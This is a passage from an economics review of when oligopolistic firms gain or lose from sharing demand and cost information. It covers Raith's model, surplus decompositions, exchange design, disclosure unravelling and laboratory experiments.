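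When firms set prices, sharing information about demand has different effects from sharing information about costs. Suppose A's sales are a_A − p_A + 0.5p_B, and B's follow the same pattern. The demand levels a_A and a_B are independent, with mean 12 and variance v, and production costs nothing. Prices respond to demand just as they responded to costs. Without sharing, each firm raises its price by 1/2 a point for each point of its own demand. With sharing, it raises its price by 8/15 of a point for each point of its own demand and 2/15 for each point of its rival's. But a firm with strong demand also has a high markup, so when A reports strong demand and B raises its price, A gains customers in the seasons when it earns the most on each sale.

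Joint profit therefore rises by 0.104v. Consumer surplus falls by 0.086v, mainly because each firm now charges even more when buyers most want its product. Total surplus rises by 0.019v, whereas it fell in the cost example, even though prices respond to the unknown in exactly the same way. Sharing narrows the gap between the two prices in both examples. In the cost example, the gap steered buyers towards the product that was cheaper to make, so narrowing it was wasteful. Here both products cost the same to make, so the gap only drives some buyers away from the product they prefer, and narrowing it helps.

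Dai and Merotto prove the same effects for any number of firms that set prices, sell substitutes and have independent demands. Every exchange of information that changes prices raises joint profit and total surplus but lowers consumer surplus, and full sharing is worst for buyers.

They also drop the assumption that firms commit to sharing before they learn their own cost or demand. In their model, each firm learns this first and then reports to an intermediary, which privately recommends a price to each firm. If the private information is about costs, no such scheme can affect prices. A high-cost report makes rivals charge more, which benefits low-cost firms the most, so they would all claim to have high costs. If the information is about demand, a scheme can work by giving firms that report weak demand better information about their rivals, but only if the weakest possible demand is far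 below average (less than a fifth of the average in the example). Price setters who would gain from sharing demand data may therefore be unable to do so unless someone can check the reports.

When information is specific to each firm, firms mostly prefer whichever choice, sharing or not, gives higher total surplus. *Robust results on the sharing of firm-specific information* (Amir, Jin and Troege, 2010) shows this for any number of firms, identical or not, and any mixture of substitutes and complements. Firms reveal their information except when it concerns costs and they compete on price, in which case keeping it private gives higher total surplus. Sakai's price setters with highly correlated costs are an exception, since they would gain from a joint agreement that lowers total surplus. The result also does not cover buyers, who lose from sharing in the two-firm examples above unless the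 firms would otherwise not learn their own costs.

### When there are many firms

In Sakai's model, where firms set quantities and have private costs, sharing cost information raises profits and total surplus with any number of firms. It lowers consumer surplus when there are nine or fewer firms. With ten or more, consumers can gain, but only if the products are moderately close substitutes and the firms' costs are positively correlated.

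With g again standing for how closely the products of quantity setters compete, and n for the number of firms, buyers gain if the correlation exceeds

(4 + (n − 1)g²) / (g²(n − 1)(n − 2 − (n − 1)g)),

provided that the denominator is positive. At g = 0.5, the threshold is 0.79 for ten firms, 0.22 for twenty and 0.06 for fifty. With ten firms, g must also lie between about 1/3 and 2/3. Buyers never gain if costs are independent, or if the products are identical, however many firms there are.

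A firm's response to its own cost explains why correlation helps. Suppose there are ten firms, with g = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. A firm whose cost is one point above average suspects that its rivals' costs are high too. It expects them to produce less, so it cuts its own output by only 0.18 units. Once the firms share, it can tell whether its cost is high compared with the others', and it cuts output by 0.67 units for each point by which its cost exceeds the industry average. Buyers then get more of the products that are cheap to make that season and less of the others. They benefit from this shift only if the products differ, and total output still responds less to costs than it did before sharing. With few firms, the effect of this weaker response always outweighs the benefit of the shift.

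Sakai concludes that an exchange among many firms is likely to benefit both firms and buyers, and suggests using taxes and subsidies to compensate buyers when there are few firms. In the two-firm quantity example, the firms gain more than four times what buyers lose, so they could fund that compensation and still come out ahead. But few of the markets where economists worry about information exchange have ten or more comparable firms, and with fewer firms, buyers in the model lose unless someone compensates them.

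When price setters share information about their private costs, total surplus falls however many firms there are, and buyers always lose if the products are substitutes. The firms are more likely to gain as their number grows. When costs are almost perfectly correlated, two firms profit from sharing only if g is above 0.78, but the threshold is 0.19 for ten firms and 0.04 for fifty.

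## Theory: why the sign changes

In the last two sections, the effect of sharing changed sign with almost every assumption. In *Product Differentiation, Uncertainty and Price Coordination in Oligopoly*, Raith (1996) showed that one profit function covers nearly all of these models, and that two principles explain most of their results about firms. To explain the effects on buyers and society, we also need Sakai's breakdown of surplus.

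### One profit function

Let s_A and s_B be the two firms' actions, which can be either quantities or prices. In a simplified version of Raith's function,

profit of A = (b + t_A − s_A − ε × s_B) × s_A.

The bracket is A's margin on each unit if the firms set quantities, and A's sales if they set prices. b is a constant. A's unknown, t_A, is how much better than average A's situation is because of strong demand or low cost. The number ε (epsilon) is how much the bracket shrinks when B's action rises by one. It equals g in the earlier quantity examples and −d in the price examples. Actions are strategic substitutes if ε is positive and strategic complements if it is negative. With more than two firms, the sum of the rivals' actions replaces s_B.

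The unknowns t_A and t_B may be identical, unrelated or anything in between, and each firm may observe its own with or without noise. Different choices of these features turn Raith's model into those of Clarke, Vives, Gal-Or, Li, Shapiro, Sakai and Kirby. Novshek and Sonnenschein's model fits only if the signals contain no noise.

### What a rival learns

Suppose A has good news, so it plans to do more, and it reveals the news to B.

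B may infer from the news that its own situation is good too. B then also does more, which hurts A if actions are strategic substitutes and helps A if they are complements. Raith calls this a direct adjustment.

B also learns that A will do more, so B does less if their actions are substitutes and more if they are complements. Raith calls this response a strategic adjustment, and it raises A's expected profit in both cases.

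Raith's first principle is that a firm gains when its rivals learn more about its situation. The second is that when rivals learn more about their own situations, the firm gains if the firms' actions are complements and loses if they are substitutes.

The principles explain why firms that set quantities and sell identical goods conceal demand forecasts but reveal costs. Suppose A alone knows demand exactly, and tells B that demand is one point above average. The direct adjustment raises B's output by 1/2. But B also expects A to make 1/3 of a unit more, and cuts its output by half of that, or 1/6. B's output therefore rises by 1/3 in total, and the value of the information to A falls from 0.25 to 0.111 when demand has a variance of 1. If A instead tells B that A's cost is one point below average, B learns nothing new about demand or its own cost. B cuts its output by 1/3 because it expects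 A to produce more, and the value of the information to A rises from 0.25 to 0.444.

In general, disclosing is a dominant strategy if the firms' unknown values are unrelated, or if each firm already knows its own value exactly, because rivals then make only strategic adjustments. It is also dominant if the firms have a common value and actions are complements, because the direct and strategic adjustments both help. With a common value and substitutes, the direct adjustment is larger, so every firm conceals. Price competition with uncertain costs is an exception, explained below.

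### Noise in what a firm knows about itself

Raith noticed a problem with economists' earlier view that the demand and cost results differ because of the distinction between common and private values. In the models with private costs, firms gain from sharing even when their costs are almost perfectly correlated and therefore practically a common value.

In the quantity example with private costs, sharing adds 0.306v to each firm's profit if the costs are uncorrelated and have variance v. The gain shrinks as the correlation between costs rises, to 0.037v at 0.9 and 0.004v at 0.99, but it never becomes a loss. However, firms with noisy signals of a common cost do lose by pooling them.

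The difference comes from noise in what each firm knows about its own cost. Most models with private costs assume that each firm knows its cost exactly, so it learns nothing about it from its rival. If each firm instead observes its own cost with an error as variable as the cost itself, two quantity setters with identical goods gain from pooling only if the correlation between their costs is below about 0.73. Above that, each firm learns so much about its own cost from its rival's signal that the direct adjustments outweigh the strategic ones.

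To predict whether firms will want to share information, we need to know how well each firm understands its own position as well as how similar the firms are.

### When pooling pays

In a pool, a firm also receives its rivals' information. Raith finds that pooling always raises profits if the unknowns are unrelated or if each firm knows its own exactly, again leaving aside price setters with uncertain costs. For n firms with a common value, pooling pays if

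4(1 − ε) > (n − 1) × ε² × (1 + n × r),

where r is the correlation between any two firms' signals. With strategic complements, this always holds. With substitutes, it is hardest to satisfy when r is close to one, which is the case if the signals are nearly perfect. Even then, it holds whenever ε is below 2/(n + 1), the threshold that Currarini and Feri give, so below it pooling pays at any precision.

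At the other extreme, when the signals are almost pure noise, r is close to zero and the condition holds if ε is below 2(√n − 1)/(n − 1). Above this second threshold, pooling is never profitable. Between the two thresholds, whether it is profitable depends on the precision of the signals.

| Number of firms | Pooling always pays if ε is below | Pooling never pays if ε is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
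| 3 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

### The variance rule and where it fails

As in the earlier examples, A's expected profit is the square of its average action plus the variance of its action. Sharing leaves the average unchanged, so A gains if and only if sharing makes its action vary more.

The rule covers quantity setters, and price setters with uncertain demand. It can fail if sharing changes average actions, as in Lagerlöf's market where the price cannot fall below zero. It also fails when firms set prices and their costs are uncertain. A's profit is then

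(p_A − c_A) × (a − p_A + d × p_B),

which contains the term −d × c_A × p_B. This is A's cost of serving the customers that B's price sends its way, and Raith's other cases have no such term.

In the earlier example with d = 0.5 and unrelated private costs, sharing raises the variance of each firm's price from 0.250v to 0.302v. By the variance rule, each firm should gain 0.052v. But B now charges more when A's cost is high, which lowers A's profit by 0.067v through the extra term, so A loses 0.014v overall. If firms know their own costs, the variance of the markup gives the right answer, as in the last section.

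Sharing also raises the correlation between the two prices, from zero to 0.47. Economists often assume that price setters profit when their prices move together. Gal-Or had attributed the firms' loss to a lower correlation, but Raith points out that they lose even though the correlation rises.

Raith found few general results for this case, and one of them was wrong. He concluded that with enough firms, a price setter would want to reveal its cost after all. Hornig and Stadler, in *No Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, corrected the error. In the notation of the example, revealing pays only if

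(n − 1) × d × (4 + 3d) > 4 × (2 + d).

Five firms would satisfy this with d = 0.5. But if all five raised their prices by 1, each would lose one unit of sales from its own increase and gain two from its rivals' increases, so buyers would buy more when all prices rose. The model rules this out by requiring (n − 1) × d to be below 1. Hornig and Stadler show that, under this restriction, concealing is the dominant strategy for any number of firms selling substitutes.

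### Where the surplus comes from

The variance rule doesn't apply to buyers. Sakai instead splits each kind of surplus into a few variances and covariances, which sharing can push in different directions. For two firms, let

- V be the sum of the variances of the two firms' actions,
- C be the covariance between the two actions,
- M be the sum of the covariances between each firm's action and its own unknown,
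- N be the sum of the covariances between each firm's cost and its rival's price.

For firms that set quantities and face uncertain costs, M uses the negative of cost, so M is positive when firms produce more at low cost. Apart from constants, the surpluses are as follows.

| | Joint profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | −V − 2gC + M | V/2 + gC | −V/2 − gC + M |
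| Prices, uncertain demand | −V + 2dC + M | V/2 − dC − M | −V/2 + dC |
| Prices, uncertain cost | −V + 2dC + M − dN | V/2 − dC | −V/2 + dC + M − dN |

The minus sign on V in joint profit is consistent with the variance rule. The formulas hold for any way of choosing actions, and the minus sign means that variation by itself lowers profit. A firm that responds optimally varies its action only when the gain from a better match with demand or cost, or from a favourable response by its rival, exceeds this loss.

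When firms selling substitutes set quantities, the results reverse mainly because of the covariance between their outputs, C. Buyers gain when the outputs rise and fall together, because total output then varies more. The firms lose, because each sells most when its rival's high output is also pushing the price down. In the common-demand example with identical goods, pooling raises C by 0.034, so buyers gain and firms lose. With private costs, pooling lowers C by 0.444v because one firm expands when the other contracts. Firms then gain, and buyers lose even though each firm's output varies more.

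When firms set prices for substitutes, sharing raises C in all of the examples, which hurts buyers.

The effect of M depends on whether demand or cost is uncertain. When demand is uncertain, a closer match between prices and demand only transfers money from buyers to firms. When cost is uncertain, firms gain from a closer match between prices and costs at no direct expense to buyers. But sharing cost information also raises N, the link between a firm's cost and its rival's price, which hurts the firms.

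### A common cost when firms set prices

The earlier sections did not cover price setters who are uncertain about a shared cost. If d = 0.5 and the cost and the error in each firm's signal both have a variance of 1, pooling raises joint profit by 0.107, consumer surplus by 0.026 and total surplus by 0.133.

The firms gain from pooling because, without it, the less informed firm attracts customers when the cost is high and loses them when it is low. Suppose that only A knows the cost. When the cost is high, A raises its price, and some of its customers move to B, which has not raised its own price to reflect the higher cost. When the cost is low, A cuts its price and takes customers from B when they would be most profitable. If A tells B the cost, B gains 0.361 and A loses 0.139, so together they gain.

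An informed firm therefore has no reason to share the information for free, although both firms could be better off if B paid for it. Sakai finds this for any pair of substitutes. But if the goods are strong complements (d below about −0.84), B is worse off when it learns the cost. While B doesn't know the cost, A's price cuts in low-cost seasons bring B extra customers when B's margin is highest. Once B knows, A changes its price by less.

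### The signs in one table

The next table compares full sharing with no sharing for two firms that sell substitutes. In the common-value cases, the firms' signals are equally noisy and have independent errors. In the private-value cases, each firm knows its own demand or cost exactly. A ± marks a result that depends on parameters.

| Firms choose | Unknown | Firms | Consumers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
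| Quantities | Common demand or cost | ± (+ if g < 0.67, − if g > 0.83) | + | + |
| Quantities | Private demand or cost | + | − | + |
| Prices | Common demand | + | − | ± (− if d < 0.56, + if d > 0.83) |
| Prices | Common cost | + | ± (+ if d < 0.56, − if d > 0.83) | + |
| Prices | Private demand | + | − | + |
| Prices | Private cost | ± (− unless d and the cost correlation are high) | − | − |

Between the two values of g or d, the sign depends on how precise the signals are. With ten or more firms, buyers can gain when firms that set quantities share information about their private costs, but Sakai finds that buyers still lose when firms that set prices share this information.

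Firms, buyers and society can all gain in only two rows. In both, the unknown is common to the firms and their products are not close substitutes. In every row where the unknown is private to each firm, sharing hurts buyers, even where society as a whole gains. Raith judges that sharing without collusion is generally good for total surplus, and the table is mostly consistent with this. The clear exception is price setters exchanging private costs, though sharing forecasts of common demand can also lower total surplus if the products are not close substitutes.

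If the goods are complements, the signs stay the same for unrelated private values but change for common values. Quantity setters and society gain, while buyers lose if the goods are strong complements. Price setters who pool information about a common cost make everyone better off. If they pool forecasts of a common demand, buyers and society lose, and so do the firms if the goods are strong complements. Sakai calls this last combination the worst case for sharing information and notes that economists have paid it little attention.

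### Is the information used well?

Even without sharing, firms may respond too much or too little to what they know. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, compare how people or firms use their information in equilibrium with the use that would maximise welfare. Their approach covers many settings besides oligopoly.

In the quantity example with identical goods and no sharing, each firm adds 0.2 units of output for every point in its demand signal. This is more than the 0.167 that would maximise joint profit, because each firm ignores the damage that its expansion does to its rival, but less than the 0.333 that would maximise total surplus. Buyers would prefer a response even stronger than 0.333. By contrast, the price setters with d = 0.5 raise their prices by 0.286 for every point in their signals, which is less than the 0.333 that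 would maximise joint profit but more than the zero that would maximise total surplus.

Myatt and Wallace (2015), in *Cournot competition and the social value of information*, study firms that set quantities after receiving several signals, some more public (more highly correlated across firms) than others. Industry profit would be higher if firms responded less strongly to information and relied less on the relatively public signals. Buyers would be better off if firms responded more strongly and relied less on the relatively private signals. Welfare would rise if firms responded more strongly overall but shifted weight away from public signals. Firms that must pay for information buy too much of it and use it too little.

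Pooling makes every signal public, so this finding suggests that some of the benefit of better forecasts is lost. In the quantity example, total surplus would rise by 0.064 if each firm received a private forecast as accurate as the pooled one. Giving both firms the same forecast reduces that gain by 0.047, leaving the 0.016 reported earlier.

In *The social value of information and the competition motive*, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2017) model a company whose divisions sell different products. Each division maximises a mixture of its own profit and the company's total profit, so the model can range from full cooperation to full competition. Each division sees a public signal and a private signal of the market's size.

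Competition leads the divisions to give the public signal too little weight if their actions are strategic complements and too much if they are substitutes, compared with what would be best for the company. A more precise public signal is always good for society, but a more precise private signal can be harmful if actions are complements and competition is intense, because the divisions already rely too heavily on their private signals.

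These results appear to conflict with earlier ones. Vives found that society loses from private forecasts of demand whenever firms set prices, not only when competition is intense. In his model, firms start with a prior belief about demand, so a better forecast makes them adjust their prices more. In Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira's model, the divisions have no prior belief, so their prices follow the signals fully however poor the signals are, and greater precision mainly reduces mistakes.

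Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira also conclude that sharing demand information raises profits under both quantity and price competition, whereas Raith finds that quantity setters with close substitutes lose. But Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira model sharing as a more precise public signal, which adds to the firms' combined information. In Raith's model, firms only exchange forecasts they already have. In the earlier example, a survey that reveals demand to both quantity setters raises each firm's profit by 0.111 compared with no survey, yet the same two firms lose by pooling their private forecasts. The finding that sharing raises profits therefore applies to new public information, such as a government survey, and not to an exchange of existing forecasts.

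## Theory: how the terms of the exchange change the result

Most of the results so far compare full sharing with no sharing and assume that firms commit in advance and report truthfully. Real exchanges differ in who sees the pooled information, when firms decide to contribute and whether anyone can check their reports. Changing one of these terms alone can reverse a firm's decision to share.

### Access only for contributors

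In Vives's model, quantity setters with moderately different products (g = 0.5) face a prisoner's dilemma. Information adds 0.107 to each firm's profit if both share, but 0.122 to the profit of a firm that withdraws, because it still receives its rival's forecast. The reciprocal exchange that Kirby studies removes the dilemma when there are two firms, because a firm that withdraws loses its rival's forecast and gains only 0.099 from information.

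Kirby proves that sharing is an equilibrium whenever it makes the firms better off than not sharing. But not sharing is also an equilibrium, because a firm that contributes to an empty pool gets back only its own forecast. Firms therefore need some way to start the exchange together, such as a trade association. Kirby surveyed 64 trade associations, of which 24 ran an information exchange, and 8 of those 24 gave the results only to participants.

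With more than two firms, reciprocity can also keep firms in an exchange that lowers their profits. Suppose five firms that set quantities sell identical goods and face a common demand, with m = R = 1 as before. Information adds 0.0313 to each firm's profit if nobody shares and 0.0231 if everybody does. But a firm that leaves while the other four keep sharing gets only 0.0230, so each firm stays, although all five would earn more if the exchange closed. Buyers gain 0.055 from the exchange, and the firms together lose 0.041.

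Liu and Rahimian (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, work out when firms that sell identical goods and compete by choosing quantities will stay in such an exchange. With two firms, sharing is never an equilibrium. With more firms, the noise variance divided by the prior variance (R/m) must be below a limit, which is about 0.47 for three firms, 1.07 for five and 1.39 for ten. The limit rises towards 1.62 as the number of firms grows, because a firm that leaves a larger pool loses access to more forecasts.

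### Rising production costs

Kirby also drops the assumption that each unit costs the same to make. Suppose that making q units costs a firm h × q², so that each extra unit costs more than the last. For n firms with identical goods and a common demand, pooling raises profits if

4h(1 + h) > (n − 1)(1 + nG),

where G is again the weight that a firm gives its own signal. With G = 1/2, h must exceed 0.37 for two firms and 1.44 for five. At h = 1, two firms gain 0.008 from pooling, whereas they lost 0.012 when production was free.

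Rising costs make planning errors more expensive, so better forecasts are worth more. They also limit how far a rival expands when it learns that demand is strong. In the profit formulas, they have the same effect as making the products less alike. For two firms, h = 0.37 is equivalent to g = 1/(1 + h) = 0.73, the threshold from the earlier section on common demand.

Buyers gain when the firms share their signals, whatever the value of h. Total output depends on the average signal whether or not the firms share, but it responds more strongly when they do. At h = 1, output rises by 0.27 units for each one-point increase in the average signal if the firms share and by 0.22 if they don't, and buyers gain 0.016 from sharing. When h is small, buyers want the firms to share, but the firms prefer not to. Kirby suggests that this conflict may be why government agencies often compile industry statistics.

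### Groups that shut out rivals

An exchange need not include the whole industry. In *Coalition-proof information exchanges*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1996) find that in an industry of three firms, an exchange among all three can be coalition-proof, and so can one between only two. An exchange is coalition-proof if no group of firms can gain by leaving together for another arrangement that the group's members would then keep to.

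The next table shows how both outcomes can arise. It gives how much information adds to a firm's expected profit when three firms with constant unit costs set quantities and face a common demand, with m = R = 1.

| | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 | Identical goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 0.099 | 0.080 | 0.056 |
| Two share: each member | 0.118 | 0.087 | 0.053 |
| Two share: the outsider | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.049 |
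| All three share | 0.120 | 0.083 | 0.047 |

If the products are very different (g = 0.25), everyone does best with all three firms in the exchange. At g = 0.5, two members do better without the third firm, although it would gain by joining. Buyers would also benefit from its joining, since they gain 0.033 when two firms share and 0.070 when all three do. If the products are identical, no exchange is worth starting.

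That last result changes when more firms are outside the exchange. *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Currarini and Feri, 2007) models firms that agree in pairs to swap forecasts of a common demand. Two firms that sell identical goods and compete by setting quantities can gain from a swap if they have enough other rivals and the firms' forecasts are closely correlated. The swap helps each of the two predict the outsiders' forecasts, and therefore their output, while the outsiders learn nothing in return.

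Firms that share information can gain very little compared with the harm to their competitors. Suppose four firms sell identical goods, and the correlation between any two firms' forecasts is 0.8. If two firms swap forecasts, the value of information rises by 0.4% for each of them and falls by 6% for each of the other two. If all four end up sharing, each gets 9% less from its information than if nobody had shared.

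Currarini and Feri use pairwise stability to see which agreements last. A set of agreements is pairwise stable if no firm wants to cancel an agreement and no two firms want to add one. Their later survey gives an example with four firms and identical goods, in which three firms share information with one another and the fourth shares with none.

- If the correlation between signals is below 0.62, the fourth firm doesn't want to join.
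- Between 0.62 and 0.71, the fourth firm wants an agreement and the others accept, so the group of three does not last.
- Above 0.71, the fourth firm still wants to join, but the three members refuse. They can already predict its signal well from their own.

With three or more firms, sharing among all of them is always pairwise stable. Pairwise stability is a weak test because a firm can cancel only one agreement at a time. With four firms, identical goods and a correlation above 0.53, full sharing also survives a stricter test in which a firm can cancel all of its agreements at once.

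Exclusion can also arise when each firm observes a different part of demand, so that one firm's signal gives no information about another's. A signal is then worth less to a firm if many rivals already use it. Under Currarini and Feri's conditions, eight firms with identical goods could split permanently into a group of five and a group of three. Firms in the larger group would like to swap signals with firms in the smaller one, but the smaller group would refuse because five firms already use each signal they would receive.

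### Deciding after seeing the information

Firms often decide whether to disclose information only after they have seen it. If they can prove their statements, silence may reveal as much as disclosure. Suppose firm A competes with firm B by choosing how much to produce. A's unit cost is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, and A can prove it with audited accounts. A wants B to think that A's cost is low, because B will then produce less.

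If B assumes that a silent A has an average cost of 3, A gains by proving a cost of 1 or 2. B can work this out, so it takes silence to mean a cost of 3, 4 or 5, which average 4. A then gains by proving a cost of 3 as well. By the same reasoning, A next gains by proving a cost of 4. Only a firm with a cost of 5 then has no reason to disclose it, so B can infer that cost from silence. Economists call this unravelling.

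*Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives conditions under which firms that can make certified statements reveal all their information. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (2014) extends these conditions and applies them to several kinds of games, including those with strategic complements.

Firms that would have committed in advance to conceal information can be forced to disclose it if they decide after seeing it. Firms that sell identical goods and compete by setting quantities prefer to keep their forecasts of common demand private. But a firm that has just received a weak forecast wants its rival to see it, so that the rival cuts output. Rivals then take silence as a sign of a strong forecast, and this unravelling leads the firms to disclose everything, which benefits buyers at the firms' expense.

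The outcome is worse when firms set prices and their costs are private. Each firm wants to appear to have high costs so that its rival charges more. High-cost firms therefore prove their costs, and the rest have to disclose theirs too. In the earlier two-firm example, full disclosure of costs hurts the firms, their buyers and society overall.

Unravelling can stop early if a firm might have no information to disclose, a point Currarini and Feri credit to a 2005 paper by Jansen. Suppose there is an even chance that A doesn't know its own cost, and A can't prove when it doesn't know. B then can't tell whether a silent A is uninformed or is hiding a high cost. In equilibrium, A discloses costs of 1, 2 and 3 and hides costs of 4 and 5. B takes silence to mean an average cost of 3.43, so A benefits from staying silent when its cost is 4 or 5.

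*Information Acquisition and Strategic Disclosure in Oligopoly* (Jansen, 2008) applies this idea to firms that pay to research the demand they all face but sometimes learn nothing. The firms disclose news that makes rivals compete less and hide the rest. Whether they set quantities or prices, they can earn more this way than by committing to share everything or nothing, if the cost of acquiring information doesn't rise too steeply.

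Firms and regulators may disagree about when firms should decide whether to share information. *Partial Information Sharing in Cournot Oligopoly* (Jansen, 2004) finds that firms competing on quantity prefer voluntary disclosure to an advance commitment if information is cheap enough to acquire, while an antitrust authority prefers it if information is expensive enough.

### Reports that nobody can check

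If nobody can check the reports, every quantity-setting firm in the cost example will claim to have low costs. Ziv (1993), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly: The Truth-Telling Problem*, shows that firms that can mislead their rivals always do, and looks for a way to give them an incentive to report truthfully.

One way to make reports truthful is to charge firms for favourable ones. In the earlier example, two firms set quantities, and each has a cost of 1 or 5 with equal chance. A firm with a cost of 5 would gain 4 by persuading its rival that its cost is 1. A firm whose cost is 1 gains 6.67 when its rival believes it. If firms must pay a fee between these two amounts to report a low cost, only low-cost firms will report one.

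The fee may exceed the gain from sharing. Each firm reports a low cost half the time, so it pays at least 2 on average, while sharing raises its profit by only 1.22. If the money is wasted, the firms would rather not share. Ziv solves this by having the rivals pay each other. In the example, each firm then receives on average what it pays, and both keep the full gain from sharing.

The intermediary in Dai and Merotto's model charges no fees and instead rewards honesty with information. In their scheme for firms that set prices and privately know their own demand, the intermediary asks each firm whether its demand is low or high. If every firm reports low demand, it sometimes announces this. A firm learns more by reporting low demand, but its rivals then charge less on average. Only a firm with weak enough demand accepts this trade-off, because it gains least from higher rival prices.

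When such a scheme works, it benefits every firm, whatever its demand. But the firms' joint profit is always lower than it could be if the intermediary saw their data directly. The scheme also becomes harder to run as the number of firms grows, demand strengthens or unit costs fall, because each change gives firms a stronger incentive to raise their rivals' prices. An intermediary can avoid the problem if firms give it access to their records before they know what the records will show.

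The impossibility result for private costs, described earlier, is specific to price competition. Dai and Merotto note that Goltsman and Pavlov found conditions under which a similar scheme works for two firms that set quantities and have private costs.

### An intermediary that adds noise

Firms might share information more willingly if an intermediary added random noise to each firm's report before using it. Liu and Rahimian study this for firms that choose quantities, sell identical goods and face a common demand. Their intermediary combines the noisy reports into one estimate of demand and gives it only to the firms that contributed.

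With two firms, noise alone never makes sharing worthwhile. When m = R = 1, information is worth 0.0800 to each firm without an exchange and 0.0741 with a noiseless one. If the intermediary adds noise with a variance of 1 to each report, information is worth 0.0763, and with a variance of 10 it is worth 0.0795. Noise hides the two firms' forecasts from each other equally well, so adding more only brings the firms closer to not sharing.

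The result changes if the intermediary has a signal of its own, perhaps from sales on its platform, and shows it only to contributors. Even a poor signal can lead both firms to join. Suppose the error in the intermediary's signal has a variance of 5, against 1 for the firms' own forecasts. If its rival has joined, a firm gets 0.0764 by joining and 0.0761 by staying out. Both join to avoid being the only firm without the signal, even though each would get 0.0800 if the intermediary didn't exist.

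If the outside signal's variance is 10, the signal no longer attracts both firms. When a firm's rival has joined, joining with clear reports is worth 0.0753 to the firm and staying out is worth 0.0780. Adding enough noise to hide the reports almost completely raises the value of joining to 0.0807. But the firms then learn almost nothing from each other, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the outside signal.

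Liu and Rahimian therefore conclude that the intermediary should add the least noise that persuades every firm to join. They also find that the noise needed can be so heavy that total surplus is lower than without sharing. But their welfare formula assumes that firms that join use only the intermediary's estimate and ignore their own clear forecasts. If the two firms in the last example use both, total surplus is 0.006 higher than without an exchange, even with very heavy noise. With clear reports, it would be 0.021 higher, if the firms could be made to join.

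### Shocks that firms either detect or miss

In most of these models, each firm has a forecast that is always somewhat inaccurate. *Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors* (Çelik, Çavdar and Pazour, 2026) instead studies sudden increases in demand that a firm either detects or misses. There are no false alarms, and the firms decide whether to join an exchange before they know which of them will detect the next increase.

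This change can reverse the classic result for firms that set quantities and face a common demand. Suppose two firms sell identical goods, production costs almost nothing and shocks are rare. If each firm detects half of the shocks, its private information removes about half of its uncertainty about demand, as a forecast with G = 1/2 does. Pooling two such forecasts removes two thirds of the uncertainty, but pooling detections removes three quarters, because both firms learn of a shock if either detects it. Sharing detections therefore raises the value of information to each firm by 4%, whereas sharing forecasts lowers it by 7%.

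According to Çelik and colleagues' conditions, two identical firms with almost no production costs gain from sharing whenever each detects more than about 30% of shocks. If each detects between about 20% and 30%, they gain only if shocks are common enough, and below about 20% they never gain. If costs rise steeply with output, with Kirby's h above about 0.21, they gain from sharing at any detection rate. Clarke's inference that such firms must be colluding if they share therefore depends on the kind of information they have.

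If the firms differ, one of them may refuse to share information. When only their costs differ, the higher-cost firm may refuse, because its rival can expand more cheaply after learning of a shock. When only their detection rates differ, the better-informed firm may refuse, because it gives more information than it receives.

Çelik and colleagues also simulate three firms selling in up to four markets. A firm that is better informed than the other two never joins the exchange when all three sell in every market, but it sometimes joins when they have fewer markets in common.

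### Prices that cannot fall below zero

In the first section's market, where the demand level is either 6 or 18, two uninformed firms plan only for high demand because prices can't be negative. Lagerlöf calls this the boldness effect. Learning the demand level makes the firms more cautious, which lowers average total surplus from 81 to 80.

The exception is narrow, because firms produce more cautiously if they must pay for unsold or worthless output. In this example, a unit cost of just 0.2 is enough to make informed firms better for society again. Lagerlöf also finds that the effect weakens as the number of firms grows, and disappears in the limit. It therefore matters most in markets with few sellers, highly uncertain demand and goods that cost almost nothing to produce.

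The limit on prices also means that the same market can have two equilibria. Suppose production is free and the demand level is 9 or 15 with equal chance. If each of two uninformed firms expects the other to make 4 units, its best choice is also 4. But if each expects the other to make 5, its best choice is 5, because it then does better to plan only for strong demand. The effect of learning demand depends on which equilibrium the firms were in.

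| | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed, cautious | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Uninformed, bold | 5 | 12.5 | 70.25 |
| Informed | 3 or 5 | 17 | 68 |

The firms gain from learning demand in either case. Society gains if they were cautious before and loses if they were bold.

These comparisons are between cases where every firm knows demand and cases where none does, so they apply most directly to a public survey. In Malueg and Tsutsui's earlier example, the firms instead have private information they could share.

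Lagerlöf expects the opposite effect when firms set prices, but doesn't work out a full model. Sales can't be negative, so an uninformed firm risks little by charging a price that suits only a strong market. Better information would then lead to lower prices on average. If production costs are low enough, these lower prices could outweigh the harm society usually suffers when price-setting firms learn about demand.

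## Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenters control what each firm knows when it chooses its output or price, which outsiders can rarely observe in a real market. The players, typically students, take the roles of firms and earn money according to their profits. The experimenters record what the players disclose and compare it with a model's predictions.

### Choosing to share before knowing

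*The impact of information sharing opportunities on market outcomes* (Cason, 1994) tested the classic theory directly by having players choose whether to share before they learned anything. In 15 sessions, players set prices in pairs and met a new rival every period. Both firms in a pair faced the same unknown demand or unit cost, which one player learned exactly while the other was less well informed. The goods were either substitutes or complements. The theory's prediction changes with the type of unknown and with the type of goods.

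| Unknown | Goods are substitutes | Goods are complements |
|---|---|---|
| Common demand | Share | Conceal |
| Common cost | Conceal | Share |

Cason's results support the theory, although he considered the problem too hard for undergraduates or managers to solve without training in game theory. He found that simple trial-and-error rules lead players to the best choice. Companies get less practice than the players in an experiment, since a firm may decide only once whether to join a trade association's information exchange.

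In theory, firms that sell substitutes and compete by choosing quantities should conceal what they know about common demand. *Information Sharing and Tacit Collusion in Laboratory Duopoly Markets* (Cason and Mason, 1999) studied 45 duopolies in which sellers chose outputs repeatedly, and found that they generally shared information when they could. Cason and Mason think risk aversion is the likely reason. The theory assumes that firms care only about expected profit, but a cautious player may give up some profit to reduce uncertainty. A company with many shareholders has less reason to do this, so it may conceal information that a student in an experiment would share.

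### Choosing after seeing the information

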